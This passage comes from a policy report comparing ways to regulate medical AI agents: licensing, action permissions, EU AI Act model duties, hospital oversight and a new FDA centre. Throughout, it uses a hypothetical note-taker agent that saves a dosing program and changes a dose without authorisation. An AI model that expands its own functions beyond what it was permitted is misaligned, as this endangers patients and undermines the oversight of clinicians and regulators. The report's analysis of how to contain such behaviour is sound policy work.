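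- **Now:** regulators could decline to enforce some requirements, as the FDA already does for low-risk software. Alternatively, they could classify some systems with a medical purpose as something other than medical devices.
- **Medium term:** companies could choose a voluntary alternative pathway, in which regulators would rely less on a single approval before sale and more on data from actual use. A company that misbehaved could lose this option and have to use the ordinary route.
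- **Long term:** an agent could earn autonomy in stages, as a doctor does during training.

Freyer and colleagues think the medium-term changes are the most realistic. They see sandboxes, in which a regulator helps a few companies test products under supervision, as too labour-intensive for widespread use.

Freyer and colleagues proposed the voluntary pathway because broad agents can't readily get through the ordinary route. Sending a bad product back to that route would therefore be a harsher penalty than it might look, since many companies would have to leave the market. The threat would work only if the regulator had the data to detect a problem and the staff to act on it.

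*The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* also proposes a voluntary FDA pathway for autonomous software. The developer would be responsible for monitoring the software after sale, in partnership with hospitals and clinicians where appropriate. The existing pathways would remain for other devices.

Continuous oversight suits a product that changes. If doctors often asked the note-taker for diagnoses, the regulator could see this in usage data and demand evidence or a restriction. But it would learn of the dosing program from that data only if the company had to report every program the agent saved. The regulator would also need to know what the agent was supposed to do to judge whether it performed well.

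The FDA can already decline to enforce some rules, but a new pathway would probably need legislation. Between 2017 and 2022 it tested a precertification programme, which would have given trusted software companies a lighter review of their products. It concluded that it couldn't fully implement the approach under its existing powers.

### Authorising actions instead of purposes

A regulator could also authorise a list of actions. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for kidney care, recommends explicit thresholds for what an agent may do automatically, what a clinician must confirm and what the agent must escalate. The thresholds would depend on the task and the harm an error could cause. For example, an agent might watch for missing tests on its own.

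For the note-taker, an authorisation might look like this:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read today's consultation and recent test results | Automatic |
| Write a draft note | Automatic |
| Save the note to the patient's record | After the doctor approves it |
| Change a prescription | Never |
| Run a program | Only for formatting, without access to the record |
| Keep a program for another patient | Never |

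Rules that limit an agent's actions don't depend on anyone's intentions, and a company can enforce many of them with ordinary software. They could also still apply when the agent changes its plan. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents need such limits, as well as ways to recover from errors and trace the evidence they used.

The AMA moved in this direction in October 2026, when it released a framework with four questions, which cover the tasks an AI agent may perform, the situations in which it may perform them and who is accountable (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). The headline of Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, summarises the framework's principle as earning "clinical authority through evidence".

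Medicine already has devices that act by themselves within fixed limits. Modi (2026), in *Beyond Terminator Narratives*, gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which monitor the heart's rhythm and deliver treatment when it meets programmed criteria. The device doesn't wait for a doctor to approve each shock, because the patient could die in the meantime.

The main difficulty is that a language model can put almost anything into a text box, whereas a defibrillator has a narrow set of signals and treatments. Several permitted actions can also combine into a function that nobody authorised, such as changing the dose in the note-taker's draft.

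Supporters can reply that permissions still limit the damage, because a dose the agent should never have suggested can't reach the pharmacy without a doctor's approval. This holds as long as the doctor reads the draft. If the agent asks for approval 80 times a day, the doctor may start clicking through the requests, so a regulator would need to require approval only for the actions that matter most.

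Permissions can't fully replace a stated purpose either. Computer security specialists follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its job requires. Somebody must first describe that job. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, for instance, sorts clinical AI into green, yellow and red zones, though the same model could do the tasks in all three. Summarising a chart for a clinician is green, suggesting a diagnosis is yellow, and prescribing autonomously is red.

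If a product is already a medical device, the FDA could probably review its permissions as part of the design and require tests of them without a new law. But it couldn't use device law to impose the same requirements on a general-purpose agent that never qualified as a device.

### Regulating the model's capability

Besides setting rules for finished products, the EU AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. According to *Healthy AI*, by the law firm Sheppard, these companies must document how they developed and trained the model and what they intend it for, publish a summary of the training data, and support the companies that build on the model.

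Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though a provider can contest this and the European Commission can add other models.

A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

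6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That model would fall below the computation threshold, although it could probably discuss almost any disease. A company could also train a much smaller model specifically for diagnosis. The amount of computation roughly indicates a model's general ability but is a poor measure of medical risk.

This is the only alternative here that clearly covers an ability nobody uses. A provider might have to test a powerful model before any doctor asks it for a diagnosis. But the Act's extra duties concern large-scale risks, including serious threats to public health, and don't require the provider to prove that the model diagnoses well. The EU has enacted these duties, while the United States would need legislation to impose comparable binding rules.

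A 2026 White House executive order suggested voluntary review of some powerful models before release, mainly for national security. Bergman, discussing the order, objects that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". A test of the model alone can't show whether a specialist or a patient will act on its answers. The FDA's proposed competency tests would therefore use the finished device.

Still, a correction to the model may improve hundreds of products at once, including chatbots that device law doesn't cover. Regulating the model could also help when one company builds it, another adapts it and a third supplies plug-ins. Penn LDI notes that nobody may be clearly accountable to regulators for such a product. Documentation from the model's provider would give the device maker some of the facts it needs.

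Evaluators could test for self-expansion by checking whether a model tends to write and keep tools without permission. The result would be incomplete because the surrounding software determines whether the agent can save anything. A model that behaves well in one product may behave differently in another that rewards it for finishing tasks quickly.

### Making the hospital responsible

Hospitals know which patients and staff use an AI system, and they can switch it off. Bergman wants them to manage each tool from purchase to retirement, measure its results in their own patients, and set up procedures for escalating problems and reporting harm. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system sold with hospital record software, to show that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results at a given hospital.

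Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress should write a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks regulators should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

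EU law already has lighter rules for devices that hospitals make for their own patients. Another precedent is CLIA, the US system for regulating clinical laboratories, which requires them to have local expertise, verify and monitor their tests, and undergo outside review. Researchers including Weissman, who led the experiment with GPT-4 and Llama-3, and Herman have suggested CLIA as a model for AI.

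But hospitals may not be able to do this. Robert Califf, another former FDA commissioner, warned in a report covered by Stanford Medicine (2025) that no US health system could validate an AI algorithm once it was in use. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* reports a 2025 survey in which 84% of health systems had an AI steering committee but only 10% had an automated inventory of the AI tools running in their clinics. A hospital that can't list the AI tools it bought is unlikely to know which programs those tools have written.

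Gottlieb's plan partly answers this by covering only academic centres, which have more expertise than most hospitals. These centres could also start with a few tools and add more later. CLIA shows that outside reviewers can support local oversight, so hospitals wouldn't have to judge themselves unaided. But OR Manager (2025) reports that legal experts worry small community hospitals may lack the resources to test AI rigorously. The rural clinic in Bergman's example would have the same problem, and the shortage of doctors that makes it need the AI also leaves few doctors to supervise it.

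A capable hospital could handle a doctor's unlisted use of a tool better than most regulators could. It could allow the note-taker to suggest diagnoses only in the cardiology department, and check the results. It could also require staff to approve any program before the agent reuses it. In both cases the hospital would choose its own purpose for the tool and test the tool against it. These controls would not protect a patient who uses a chatbot at home.

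Hospitals can adopt most of these practices without a new law. Gottlieb's framework would need one, and a full equivalent of CLIA probably would too.

### Taking AI out of the device category

Robert Kim, a legal scholar at Ohio State University, makes the most radical case in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026), arguing that treating AI as a device is a category error. Congress wrote the 1976 device law for physical objects. The FDA extended it to software in the late 1980s, which Kim compares to classifying ways of peeling potatoes as kitchen appliances. The agency then treated AI as a kind of software.

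Kim thinks this second step is also mistaken. Engineers write ordinary software as instructions for a particular function, and a reviewer can inspect those instructions. A machine-learned model gets its function from statistical patterns in data. The same type of model has recognised speech, sorted images and classified particle collisions, so a model's structure reveals little about what it does. Kim compares reviewing the software around the model to judging a drug's safety by its capsule.

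Kim also objects that the FDA has classified AI by its functional relationship to software and devices rather than by its own characteristics. But device law often classifies things by function on purpose. The tongue depressor and the craft stick differ only in their uses. Congress has also accepted the FDA's approach to some extent. In 2016 it removed certain software functions from the definition of a device but left others in, and it later authorised change control plans that the FDA uses for AI.

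Kim's argument is more persuasive about evidence than about definitions. Nearly all AI devices have reached the market by showing substantial equivalence to an earlier device. Two models with the same purpose and similar average accuracy may fail on different patients, and a reviewer can't learn this from their code. But better testing could fix much of that problem without a new category.

Kim suggests moving the regulation of medical AI to either the FDA centre that regulates drugs or a new centre designed for AI. The drug centre has a stronger tradition of clinical trials, which would help because few AI devices have public evidence of better outcomes for patients. But the move would do little about excess capability, because US law also defines most drugs by intended use. The FDA approves drugs for particular indications, and doctors can prescribe them off-label.

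A new centre could start with a different definition if Congress wrote one, but Kim's distinction between AI and software would still classify parts of a self-expanding agent differently. The model that writes the dosing program is a statistical system, while the program is ordinary code. Kim notes that today's medical models are locked, meaning they don't keep learning as people use them. The agent could therefore gain a new function without any change to the model the centre had reviewed.

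### How much could the alternatives replace?

The three cases come out quite differently under each approach:

| Approach | Unused ability | Doctor asks for a diagnosis | Agent keeps a dosing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | No effect | The AI must refuse or hand over if this is outside its licence | Breaches the licence unless its scope covers dosing |
| Voluntary device pathway | No effect | Monitoring may lead to new conditions | The regulator can act if it receives records of saved programs |
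| Permissions | No effect unless the ability needs a restricted tool | Hard to block if the answer is only text | The software blocks it from saving the program |
| Model-level rules | The provider may have to test it | Little direct effect | Covered only if tests look for this behaviour |
| Hospital oversight | Usually no effect | Local policy decides | The hospital can stop it if it finds out |
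| Drug-style review | No effect | Resembles off-label prescribing | Probably needs a new review if the company keeps it |

Model-level rules could replace the maker's stated medical purpose as the reason for regulating a product, and permissions could partly replace it as a limit on what the product does. Licensing and hospital oversight would keep a purpose, but someone other than the maker would decide it, which would make it harder for a company to avoid regulation by leaving a use off the label.

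None of these alternatives provides another way to judge whether a product is good enough. An AI system that is wrong one time in 20 might be acceptable for suggesting which records a doctor should read first, but not for deciding who is having a stroke. The regulator needs to know the task before it can choose the test, set the pass mark or weigh the benefit against the harm.

The approaches could also work together, with a licence specifying the permitted actions, a hospital enforcing them, and the model's provider supplying information for both. The FDA and hospitals could start on permissions and local checks now, while a national licence, Gottlieb's framework and Kim's new centre would have to wait for Congress to act.

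States are moving faster by setting up sandboxes to test medical AI, Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told Hughes that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that these tools work. A sandbox could help produce that proof, at least for the version the state tested.
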